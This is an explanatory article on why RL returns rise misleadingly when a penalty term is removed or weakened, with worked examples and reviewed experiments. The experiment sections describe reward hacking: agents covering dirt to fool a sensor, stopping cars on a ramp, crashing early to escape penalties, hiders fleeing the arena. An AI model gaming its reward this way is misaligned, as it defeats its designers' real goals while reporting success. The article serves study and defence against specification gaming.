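# Misleadingly high returns when a penalty term is missing from the reward

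## What an episode return measures and why it rises when a penalty is removed

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer's code computes after each action, and in most practical tasks it is a sum of several terms. Some terms add points for progress on the task, while penalty terms subtract points for unwanted events such as collisions or wasted energy. If the designer deletes a penalty term or makes it too small, the total reward that the training software reports goes up, even though the system may be doing the task worse or causing damage. Part of the increase comes from subtracting fewer points and would appear even if the system learned nothing new.

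### Policies, trajectories and returns

The agent is the part of the system that chooses actions, such as the software that steers a robot. At each time step the agent is in some state (the robot's position, speed and battery level), takes an action and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this rule. The rule can involve chance. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions.

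An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that episode. Each step earns a reward, and the return is the sum of those rewards. A robot that earns 1 point for each of six packages and gains or loses nothing else has a return of 6.

Two episodes under the same policy rarely go the same way, since a person may step into the corridor in one and not the other. People therefore compare policies by their expected return, J, which is the average return over all the trajectories a policy could produce, weighted by probability. Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return over a sample of episodes is an unbiased estimate of it, as Knox and colleagues note. Training software usually plots this mean.

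Many algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives both the discounted and the plain sum as standard forms. The arguments below hold for either form as long as the same discount applies to every term, and most of the examples omit the discount.

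A return is an episode's score under a particular reward function and means nothing without it. If the designer changes the function, the same drive through the same corridor can get a different return.

### Penalty terms and what the designer wants

According to Knox and colleagues, a reward for a self-driving car might have to cover progress to the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger comfort and effects on people outside the car. The designer has to measure all of these and combine them into one number, usually with a weighted sum. The cost is the raw quantity that a penalty term is based on, such as collisions per episode, and the weight is the multiplier that converts it into reward points. A weight of 50 on collisions makes one collision as bad as losing 50 points of progress.

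Roijers and colleagues illustrate the role of weights with a mine that yields several minerals. The policy determines how many kilos of each mineral are extracted, the weights are the current prices per kilo, and the return is the total value of the minerals. If prices go up, the return rises even if the mine produces the same amount of each mineral.

Write T for the task return, which is the expected return from every term except the penalty. Write C for the expected cost per episode, which is never negative, and w for the weight. The full reward is the reward function with all its terms, and the return of a policy under it is

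J_full = T − wC

T and C depend on the policy, while the designer picks w. If a reward has several penalties, the same formula applies to each one, with the others included in T.

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. The agent trains on a proxy reward that stands in for this objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap between them, for a given state and action, as the proxy reward minus the true reward. If the full reward matched the true objective exactly, deleting the penalty would open a gap of w times the cost at each step where the cost occurs, and none elsewhere. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward neither favors nor penalizes an outcome it has no term for. In their example, a driving reward counts progress but omits the passengers' experience, so the agent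 loses no reward for accelerating hard.

No real full reward captures the true objective perfectly. The examples below assume it does, because that makes the effect of a missing penalty easy to isolate. But if the designer guessed w, the full return may not be the right measure either.

Unlike these penalties, a shaping term speeds up learning and does not measure an outcome the designer cares about. In research on self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues found shaping terms that reward staying near the centre of the lane and keeping the steering straight. They judged 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed to contain shaping. They studied eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight explained which part of the reward was shaping and which was the real goal.

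One form of reward shaping cannot change which policy is best, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The designer gives each state s a potential φ(s), for instance minus the distance to the nearest dirty tile, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from s to s′. Over a trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which no policy can alter, and that of the final state, which the designer sets to zero. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses this kind of shaping to help a simulated cleaning robot learn without adding a second source of error. Lane-centring rewards have no such guarantee. Deleting a penalty for leaving the lane centre raises the reported return just as deleting a collision penalty does, so a reader cannot tell from the size of the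 rise which kind of term is missing.

### Why deleting the penalty raises every return

The reduced reward is the same reward function with one or more terms deleted or given a smaller weight. If the designer deletes the penalty altogether, the return of a policy is just T. Since T = J_full + wC,

J_reduced = J_full + wC

Neither w nor C can be negative, so every policy has at least as high a return under the reduced reward as under the full one, and a strictly higher return if it ever incurs the cost. This increase requires no change in behaviour. Recomputing the rewards for last month's episodes without the penalty would raise the average return, although the collisions would be the same. The highest achievable return cannot fall either, because the policy that was best under the full reward is still available and scores at least as well under the reduced one.

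Osei proves an identity of the same form for a small simulated world. The world is a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it can lay a rug over the dirt. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the proxy return is the increase in that count over the episode. The true return is the number of deliveries to the bin. The cost is the number of patches covered, plus one if the agent is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. In every episode, whatever the policy,

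proxy return = true return + cost

We can prove the equation for J_reduced with w = 1 by checking what each patch of dirt has contributed by the end of the episode. A delivered patch adds 1 to the proxy return and 1 to the true return. A patch that the agent covered, or picked up and never delivered, adds 1 to the proxy return and 1 to the cost. An untouched patch adds nothing to any of them. The proxy return therefore equals the true return plus the cost for each patch, and so also in total.

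Osei also ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered the dirt and finished with a sensor count of 24.0 and no deliveries. The other carried dirt to the bin and finished with 23.9 and an average of 3.6 deliveries. The grid starts with 20 cells that look clean, so the covering policy earned 4 proxy points, and by the identity all 4 were cost. A reader with only the sensor counts would rate the covering policy slightly higher. An agent that Osei trained on the sensor alone also learned to use the rug. The cost equals the gap here because Osei designed it to, which designers of larger systems can seldom do.

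After retraining, the reported rise has two sources. Call the policy that was best under the full reward "old" and the policy that the agent learns under the reduced reward "new". The old report gives J_full(old), the new one gives J_reduced(new), and the difference is

reported rise = wC(old) + [T(new) − T(old)]

The accounting part is wC(old), the penalty previously subtracted from the old policy's return. It would appear even without retraining. The behaviour part is T(new) − T(old), the gain from switching policies, counting only the terms still in the reward.

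It is possible to say something about the cost from these quantities alone. Because the old policy was the best one under the full reward, J_full(new) cannot exceed J_full(old). Writing both out and rearranging gives

C(new) − C(old) ≥ [T(new) − T(old)] / w

If training finds the best policy each time, then whenever the behaviour part is positive, the unwanted thing happens more often, by at least 1/w for each point gained. Under the full reward, this change would have lost points or at best left the return the same. But training often does not find the best policy. If the first run found a poor one, the second can do better on the task while doing the unwanted thing less often. A bad second run can make the behaviour part negative.

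*Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), which concerns the automated design of reward functions, warns the program that writes them that a rise in the reward being optimised "is not by itself task progress". It uses a separate acceptance metric to choose the best reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

### The example of a delivery robot

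Suppose a delivery robot can follow either a careful policy that slows down at corners or a fast policy that does not. The fast policy makes more deliveries but hits things more often. The designer has set the weight on collisions to 50.

| | Careful policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task return T | 6 | 8 |
| Collisions per episode C | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Full return, T − 50C | 5 | −7 |
| Return without the penalty | 6 | 8 |

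Under the full reward, the careful policy has a return of 6 − 50 × 0.02 = 5, and the fast policy has a return of 8 − 50 × 0.30 = −7. Without the penalty, the fast policy has the higher return, 8 against 6, so an agent that trains well will learn it. The reported return then rises by 3, from 5 to 8. One point of the rise comes from the careful policy's expected penalty, 50 × 0.02, no longer being subtracted, and the other two come from the change in behaviour, 8 − 6. The return under the full reward falls by 12, from 5 to −7, and collisions rise from about 20 to about 300 per thousand episodes.

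On a training chart, the higher return looks like a 60 percent improvement. The chart doesn't show that the reward scale changed between the two runs.

The example depends on the 50-point collision penalty. Someone who thought a collision was only as bad as losing 5 points would score the careful policy at 5.9 and the fast one at 6.5, and would be right by that standard to choose the fast one. The arithmetic shows that we can't tell from the reported return whether the change was good, but it doesn't show how much a collision matters.

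The rise also depends on whether the designer wrote the term as a penalty or a bonus. Suppose the designer pays a bonus of 50 for each episode without a collision, where the earlier version subtracted 50 for each collision. The careful policy then has a return of 6 + 49 = 55 and the fast one 8 + 35 = 43, so the difference is still 12. If the designer deletes this bonus, the agent switches to the fast policy as before, with the same extra collisions, but the reported return drops from 55 to 8. A misleadingly high return is thus typical of missing terms that were written as subtractions. Some designers do use bonuses in practice. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulated robot for low power use and smooth movement, where most designers would subtract points for the opposite.

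### The return as a function of the weight

Designers weaken penalties more often than they delete them. In the same example, with a penalty weight of w, the careful policy returns 6 − 0.02w and the fast one returns 8 − 0.30w. The two returns are equal when 0.28w = 2, or w ≈ 7.1.

| Weight w | Careful policy | Fast policy | Best return | Collisions under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | −7.0 | 5.0 | 2% |
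| 20 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 30% |
| 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 30% |

Cutting the weight from 50 to 10 raises the best return by 0.8, but only because the same collisions are penalized less. The robot drives exactly as it did before. Below a weight of 7.1, the fast policy becomes the best one. Lowering the weight from 7.2 to 7.0 raises the collision rate from 2 percent to 30 percent, while the best return only rises from 5.86 to 5.90. A designer who lowered the weight in small steps and watched only the return would see a smooth curve, with little sign that the policy had changed.

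Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, works out a threshold of this kind for a classroom exercise. An agent on a small grid can walk eight steps to a goal that gives 10 points or four steps to a pit, which normally subtracts 10 and ends the episode. Each ordinary step subtracts 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. From the start, the route to the goal has a discounted return of 6.38. Walking into the pit becomes the best policy only when the pit's reward exceeds 7.774, but agents in training can learn to do so at a lower reward. With the pit set at +5, all ten of Jueng's training runs ended with an agent that walked into it. The pit was close and ended the episode, so the agents seldom got far enough to learn the value of the goal. Jueng calls this a failure of exploration, distinct from a badly specified reward, although the behaviour looks identical. The 7.1 threshold for the delivery robot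 also applies to the best policy, and an actual training run might switch at some other weight.

The pattern in the table is general. Let V(w) be the highest return that any policy can achieve when the weight is w:

V(w) = the maximum over all policies of T − wC

Plotted against w, each policy's return is a straight line that starts at height T and slopes downwards at a rate C, or runs flat if the policy never incurs the cost. V(w) is the upper edge of these lines. None of the lines rises, so V never rises either. V is also convex, so it is steep at small weights and flattens as the weight grows. At any weight between two others, the best policy's return is the corresponding average of its returns at the two outer weights. V is at least as high as that policy's return at each outer weight, so V at the middle weight is at most the same average of V at the outer weights.

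Where one policy is strictly best, the slope of V is minus that policy's cost. For the robot, the slope is −0.30 below the threshold and −0.02 above it.

Roijers and colleagues describe how, for rewards with several objectives, each policy's value is a linear function of the weights and the best achievable value is a piecewise linear and convex function of them. They require the weights to be positive and add up to 1, but a designer who adjusts a penalty usually holds the task weight fixed. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves both properties for any real-valued weights, so its theorems cover T − wC directly.

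A smaller penalty weight therefore gives an equal or higher best return in every task, whether or not the penalty is needed. A rising return is thus not evidence that the smaller weight is better. A designer who chose the weight with the highest return would always choose zero.

The size of the rise does carry some information, though it is about the cost. Take two weights, with w1 smaller than w2. The policy that is best at w2 is also available at w1 and scores (w2 − w1)C(best at w2) more there. The same reasoning in the other direction gives an upper limit, and together they say

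C(best at w2) ≤ [V(w1) − V(w2)] / (w2 − w1) ≤ C(best at w1)

For the robot at weights 0 and 50, the middle quantity is (8 − 5)/50 = 0.06, which lies between the collision rates of 0.02 and 0.30. A large rise in return after a small cut in the weight therefore means that the policy now in use collides often, and is a reason to look at the collision log.

### Episodes that end early

The rule for ending an episode can act as a penalty or reward that is not in the reward formula. When an episode ends, most software in effect gives the agent zero reward for every later step. Whether ending the episode raises or lowers the return therefore depends on the total reward the remaining steps would have given.

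The *DERAIL* (2020) collection of test tasks includes a minimal case in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. In one version each step gives a reward of +1, so the best policy is to keep moving to the time limit. In the other each step gives −1, so the best policy is to end the episode at once.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced failures in imitation learning, where software infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, to rewards that have the same sign at every step. A reward that is always positive works as a survival bonus and can make an agent delay finishing. In their example, an expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. With their numbers, this direct route has a return of about 0.77, while a route that goes back to the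 first state once before finishing has a return of about 1.06. A reward that is always negative favours finishing quickly, by whatever means. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both effects in small navigation tasks. Agents with positive rewards failed the tasks and always ran into the time limit. When episodes could end in several ways, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes and a lower success rate.

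Adding a constant to every reward to correct this bias can change the best policy if the agent can affect the episode's length and receives no reward after the episode ends. For example, adding 2 to every reward in the −1 version of the DERAIL task produces the +1 version and changes the best policy from leaving to staying. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) suggests an offset as one way to control the bias and describes it as leaving the best policy unchanged. That is true if all episodes have the same length, or if the agent keeps receiving the offset after the end.

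Suppose a collision ends the delivery robot's episode, and the robot loses, on average, L points it would otherwise still have earned. If T is the return without this rule, the return with it is T − LC, so the rule acts as a collision penalty with weight L. With L = 10, the careful policy scores 5.8 and the fast one 5.0, so the robot would keep driving carefully even if the designer deleted the written penalty. With L = 4, the fast policy wins, 6.8 to 5.92. If the remaining steps would have lost points, for example because of a time penalty on each step, L is negative and the rule rewards crashing.

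The pit in Jueng's exercise works the same way. A designer could cut its penalty from 10 to zero and the best policy would still avoid it, because falling in ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal. This makes the penalty look unnecessary, but if someone later changes the environment so that the agent can climb out and carry on, the protection disappears even though the reward hasn't changed.

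Some designers use the effect on purpose. In *DeepMimic* (2018), where simulated characters learn to walk and perform stunts, an episode ends when the torso or head touches the ground, and the character gets zero reward for the remaining time. This rule discourages falling and keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor.

Ending an episode early can penalize an agent even when the reward has no penalty term. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned an agent that already had some skill at landing a simulated spacecraft, while a supervisor could stop the episode if the agent misbehaved. In one test they attached no penalty to being stopped, so the agent should have kept its original policy. It learned to avoid the stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by treating a stop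 as a truncation instead of a termination. The episode still ends, but the learning rule adds the estimated value of the state that would have come next, so the agent doesn't lose future reward by being stopped.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe a hidden reward that arises when training combines termination with explicit penalties. In their method, when the robot exceeds a safety limit, the software multiplies its reward for that step and all later ones by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the severity of the violation. If the reward contains a penalty for energy use, the factor shrinks that penalty too, and at δ = 1 the penalty vanishes. Energy use tends to be high when the robot is breaking a limit on joint speed or force, so the violation reduces the penalty when it would otherwise be large. They write that the offending policy is "rewarded twice over", by whatever it gained from the violation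 and by the smaller penalty. The factor shrinks the task reward as well, so over the steps it affects, the cut-off raises the return only where the penalties outweigh the task reward. Many reward functions produce such steps, especially early in training when the agent earns little. The lunar robot's reward therefore has bonuses for low energy use in place of penalties for high use, because with no negative terms a cut-off can only lower the return.

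## What agents did in experiments when a penalty was missing or too small

A smaller penalty always gives an equal or higher best possible return, but agents trained with one do not always behave worse. Researchers have mostly used simulations to study when behaviour does get worse. They train agents on a deliberately flawed reward, then score the agents' behaviour with a second reward in which the penalty has its full weight.

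### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic study of this kind. Earlier evidence consisted mostly of individual cases. They used four environments:

- Traffic: the policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one.
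- Pandemic: the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules each day, in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. It receives test results but not the true number of infections.
- Glucose: the policy decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- Riverraid: the policy flies a plane over a river in an Atari game.

The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments and paired each with a true reward that the agents never trained on. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

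| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health penalty too small | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
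| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Within each case every network trained on the same proxy, so a rise in proxy return came from different behaviour and not from a change in the proxy's scale.

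The pandemic case with no political cost is the closest to a deleted penalty. The smaller network tightened the rules late. The larger one tightened them much earlier, and so kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its policy scored better on the proxy but worse on the true reward, because it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which can be politically damaging. A health official who worried less about unrest might still prefer the larger network's policy. As with the delivery robot, which policy is better depends on how much weight the designer thinks the missing penalty should have.

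In one traffic case, the proxy rewarded average speed, while the true reward counted commute time. Agents with small networks let the autonomous cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway far outnumbered them and no longer had to brake, so average speed rose. But the average commute got longer because the cars on the ramp stayed stopped.

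The glucose result depends heavily on whose interests count. Pan and colleagues trained the agent to minimise health risk but scored it on the expected cost to a patient who is short of money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) later used the same simulator with the objectives reversed. Its proxy reward put financial cost first and its true reward measured health, and the resulting policy sacrificed the patient's health to save money.

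Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also repeated the other two cases before testing a repair method on them. Their traffic agents again blocked the on-ramp. Without the political cost in its reward, their pandemic agent kept restrictions high even when infection rates were low. This behavior is a cruder failure than the early tightening in the 2022 study, although a political penalty would discourage both.

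The networks in the 2022 study were tiny by current standards. Its trusted baseline policies had hidden layers of 4 to 96 units. The sizes at which behaviour changed are specific to these tasks, but a designer's small test network may similarly behave well on a flawed reward that a larger network will exploit.

### Why some weakened penalties did no harm

Five of the nine proxies had a penalty that was missing or too small. Leaving out political cost and underweighting lane changes each lowered the true reward. According to the table, underweighting acceleration, health cost or smooth movement did not.

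Pan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the weight threshold in the previous section may explain part of it, since reducing a weight leaves the best policy unchanged if the weight stays above the threshold. In the pandemic experiment, early restrictions improved both remaining terms, and with the political cost gone, no remaining term discouraged them. The health penalty was weakened but not removed, and may have stayed above its threshold. Hard acceleration and braking tend to hold up the cars behind, so the commute-time term probably discouraged them already. Testing these guesses would take training runs at several weights.

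In two small tasks from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language model agent revised its own written guidelines between rounds using only the visible reward, while the experimenters also kept a hidden safety score. In a task about side effects, the agent scored 45 on the visible reward and 35 on the hidden score. Two rounds later it scored 44.3 and 37.7 and was still unsafe. In a task called Whisky and Gold, the same process raised the visible score from 1 to 44 and the hidden score from −4 to 44. The safe behaviour in that task also earned more visible reward, so the agent did not need to see the hidden score.

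The effect of a missing or weak penalty also depends on how capable the agent is. The Riverraid row for smooth movement is marked "No", apparently because it reflects the comparison of network sizes. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the same kind of proxy reward, which underweights smoothness. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. So a penalty that looks unnecessary after a short training run may be essential after a long one.

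A weak acceleration penalty may also have produced many poor policies, even though their true reward did not fall steadily with network size. To test detectors for bad policies, which a later section covers, one of the authors labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. In the two traffic tasks with a misweighted term, the author labelled 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies as problematic. These may be the acceleration and lane-change tasks, since the table has no other misweighted traffic proxies.

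Pan and colleagues also gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration and the pandemic agent better information by testing more of the population. In both experiments, the proxy return stayed about the same while the true reward fell, though only slightly in the pandemic experiment. A steady proxy return is therefore not evidence that an agent's behaviour is unchanged.

Behaviour alone does not show whether a bad policy comes from the reward or from the training. When Jueng raised the pit's reward from +5 to +20, walking into the pit became the best policy, with a discounted return of 16.86, and all ten training runs learned it. These agents behaved like the poorly trained ones at +5. Jueng could tell the two situations apart only by calculating the best policy directly, which is feasible on a small grid but rarely in a larger task.

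### Positive correlation between proxy and true reward

A designer might check a proxy by measuring whether it rises and falls with the true reward. Pan and colleagues tested this check. For each network size, they took one copy of the policy from the first 1 percent of training and another from the point where the proxy reward was highest. They ran 30 episodes and calculated the Pearson correlation between the proxy and true rewards, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

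The correlation was positive in most of the cases where reward hacking occurred. It was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones, but still high. Of the four cases tested, only the one that replaced commute time with average speed had a negative correlation. The correlation was still somewhat informative, since the pairs with very high correlation had no hacking and the negatively correlated pair had the most.

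The delivery robot shows how a high correlation can mislead. Suppose the careful policy has a collision in 2 percent of its episodes and the designer records 30 episodes. The chance that none of them contains a collision is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent. The returns with and without the collision penalty would then be identical in every recorded episode, and their correlation would be exactly 1. An agent trained without the penalty would still switch to the fast policy.

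The correlation between proxy and true reward describes only the situations the recorded policy encounters, and training changes the policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that measures correlation under a reference policy, one people already trust to behave acceptably. They point out that proxy and true reward can differ without limit in situations the reference policy never reaches. A designer who relies on correlation should at least measure it again on the trained policy. The designer should also compare the average cost before and after training, because correlation ignores averages and can be perfect even for a policy that collides in every episode.

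### Agents that left the task

A missing penalty can also make it worthwhile for an agent to avoid the task altogether. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation with movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders get +1 if the seekers can't see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10.

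Pan and colleagues report that without that last penalty, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. In 2019 the trade site Packt Hub wrote, more cautiously, that hiders would take a box and run with it "in rare cases". Baker and colleagues say the agents exploited small flaws in the environment, and their examples include hiders that stayed behind boxes as they fled the area. The behaviour seems well established, but it is less clear how often it occurred.

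A hider that has run far away earns the same +1 per step as one in a locked shelter, so the return does not distinguish them. Staying hidden rather than being seen is worth 2 points a step. If the software deducts 10 points for each step outside the square, a hider loses five times as much by leaving as it can gain. OpenAI also warned in its post about the project that reward is a poor measure of progress when agents compete, because it can stay level whether both teams are improving or neither is.

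*Reward Redesign*, the notes from a traffic project, describes an autonomous car that learned to crash early on a simulated ring road. The reward had three terms, all penalties, for the speed of traffic, the gap to the car in front and the car's own acceleration. The agent lost about 0.5 points per step while driving, or about 2,500 over a full episode of 5,000 steps. A collision ended the episode and subtracted only 1 point, so an agent that crashed at step 100 finished with about −51 and avoided roughly 2,450 points of further penalties.

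For a crash at step 100, the value L of the lost steps, as defined in the previous section, was about −2,450, far larger in size than the collision penalty. Offsetting it would take a penalty of about 2,450 at step 100 but only 50 at step 4,900, so the notes conclude that no fixed penalty can reliably solve the problem. The calculation leaves out discounting, but even with a discount factor of 0.99, the remaining steps could count for up to 50 points, which is fifty times the penalty.

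The flaw had been hard to see because the simulator's own collision avoidance overrode the agent's commands in 99.1 percent of 4,872 steps. The agent had learned to accelerate constantly and let the simulator brake, so the collisions appeared only when the developers turned the override off. The notes are one project's diagnosis and include no test that changed only the collision penalty. They do describe a safety filter that failed under the old reward but worked after the developers rewrote the reward so that it was never negative.

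### Training with and without the penalty

In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues trained groups of 12 simulated pedestrians to cross a circle under different collision penalties. They compared the groups by how many agents reached their destinations and how much energy they used, neither of which depends on the reward. The best penalty was around −0.05 per collision at each time step, compared with a reward of 10 for arriving. A much larger penalty made navigation worse. Removing the penalty also made it worse, although one might expect a crowd not to need one, since bumping into people already slows a walker down.

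This is surprising because the best policy without the penalty should do at least as well on the remaining reward terms as the best policy with it, and most of those terms are about reaching the destination. Training probably did not find that policy, and the small penalty probably helped the agents learn. If so, the penalty acted partly as a shaping term, in addition to discouraging collisions.

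The crowd experiment also shows how a separate metric can fail. In a scenario where 50 agents cross at an intersection, a penalty of −20 led most of them to stand still. This group used the least energy of all, and the problem was visible only in the success rate. Energy per second and per kilogram is 2.23 + 1.26v², where v is speed in metres per second. At the most efficient walking speed, 1.33, the two terms are equal, so walking uses twice as much energy per second as standing. An agent that stands until the time limit therefore uses less energy than one that walks at that speed for more than half of that time and arrives.

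Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *NormGym*. A newcomer agent must reach two goals in a simulated café where the other visitors follow an unwritten rule, such as which door to use. A red X marks anyone who breaks it. The reward is 10 for each goal and −0.1 per step, with penalties of 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the rule. For each of 50 rules, they trained separate agents with both penalties and with neither, using two types of network. They then tested the agents in the same café with new starting positions and goals.

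| Network | Penalties | Task success | Both goals reached, no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Fully connected | Both | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | None | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Both | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Without penalties, the agents nearly always reached their goals, usually by breaking the rule. With penalties, they mostly gave up on the task. They waited on about 55 percent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited the whole time. Waiting is a reasonable choice for an agent that has not learned the rule. Standing still for a 200-step training episode loses 20 points. Reaching both goals earns 20, but breaking the rule twice on the way loses 40, so an agent that expects to break it twice is better off waiting.

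The training returns would make the two conditions look very different. With the two penalties, the fully connected agents ended training with an average return of −25.4. Without them, an agent that reaches both goals collects 20 points minus a small deduction for its steps. Li and colleagues warn that the scales differ between the conditions. By the stricter measure in the last column, the comparison is between 6.7 and 8.0 percent, and neither reward produced an agent fit for use in a café. They removed the two penalties together and trained each agent once per rule and condition, so the experiment cannot show which penalty caused the waiting.

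In Osei's cleaning robot experiment, the agents with and without a penalty finished with the same proxy score, a sensor count of 23. The agent with no penalty covered two patches and made no deliveries, while the agent with a penalty weight of 2 covered none and made two of a possible four deliveries. The penalised agent also had the advantages of training for 800 episodes instead of 500 and of drawing half of each training batch from demonstrations of proper cleaning. Osei's figures are slightly inconsistent, because the 2 proxy points credited to the unpenalised agent would put its final count at 22.

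Return can also rise while success falls when no penalty is missing. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), one version of the agent received an estimate of its progress directly as reward, without the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Its episode reward kept rising while its success rate first rose and then fell. A designer who sees this pattern should check the shaping terms as well as the penalties.

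Excessive penalties are often easier to notice than missing ones. *Trajectory First* (2025) reports results from a robot task where the goal is to press a button. When the collision penalty was greatly increased, agents trained with an existing method avoided the button entirely, and their returns fell to near zero.

Increasing a weak penalty may also have little effect until it is large enough. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes an obstacle-avoidance task whose collision penalty was originally 0.2. In ten training runs with the penalty raised to 5, the distance to obstacles and the rate of safe success were practically unchanged. In ten runs at 10, the collision rate at the obstacle size used in training fell from 6.5 to 1.0 percent. The improvement varied between agents, and only two of the ten still succeeded safely more than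 half the time with the largest obstacles. A designer who trained only one agent at the new weight would probably have missed the benefit or misjudged its size.

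## Deciding whether a penalty can be left out

A missing penalty does harm when the agent can gain on the remaining reward terms by doing more of what the penalty would have discouraged, and that increase matters more to the designer than the gain. Both conditions depend on the task as well as the reward. Theorists have worked out cases in which both must hold, and a designer can use these results before training an agent.

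### Omitted attributes and limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who can describe only part of what they want. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. The true objective is a utility U that rises with every attribute, so something undesirable, such as collisions, enters with a minus sign. The agent optimises a proxy that rises with J < L of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

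A function R(s) measures how far the state s exceeds the resource budget, so a state is feasible only if R(s) ≤ 0. R rises with every attribute, so letting an attribute fall always frees some resources. Each attribute has a lower bound, the worst value it can take. The agent changes the state gradually and eventually brings the proxy as high as the budget allows.

By Theorem 1, if the state settles at a final point, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. If one of them were still above its lower bound, the agent could lower it slightly without changing the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does count. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the agent would not yet have reached its best state.

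The proof holds only if every further drop in k frees something the agent can use. For a missing collision penalty, each extra collision would have to increase task return a little, up to the maximum possible number of collisions. This is unlikely for the delivery robot, because beyond some speed, crashes lose it more time than the extra speed saves, so its collision rate would stop rising well short of the maximum. Theorem 1 is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

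Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an attribute to its minimum may not be a mistake. Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it must be one. Suppose that, for every u, the set of states that stay within the budget and have a utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or brings utility below u. Then for any incomplete proxy and any level u, however low, full optimisation ends with utility at or below u, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. If the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that an agent can optimise fully without utility staying below u.

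The proof of the first direction starts from a state with the highest proxy value in the set, which exists because the set is compact. From there, the agent can lower an omitted attribute and raise a counted one, reaching a feasible state with a higher proxy value. The states that maximize the proxy must therefore lie outside the set, and since they are within the budget, their utility must be below u.

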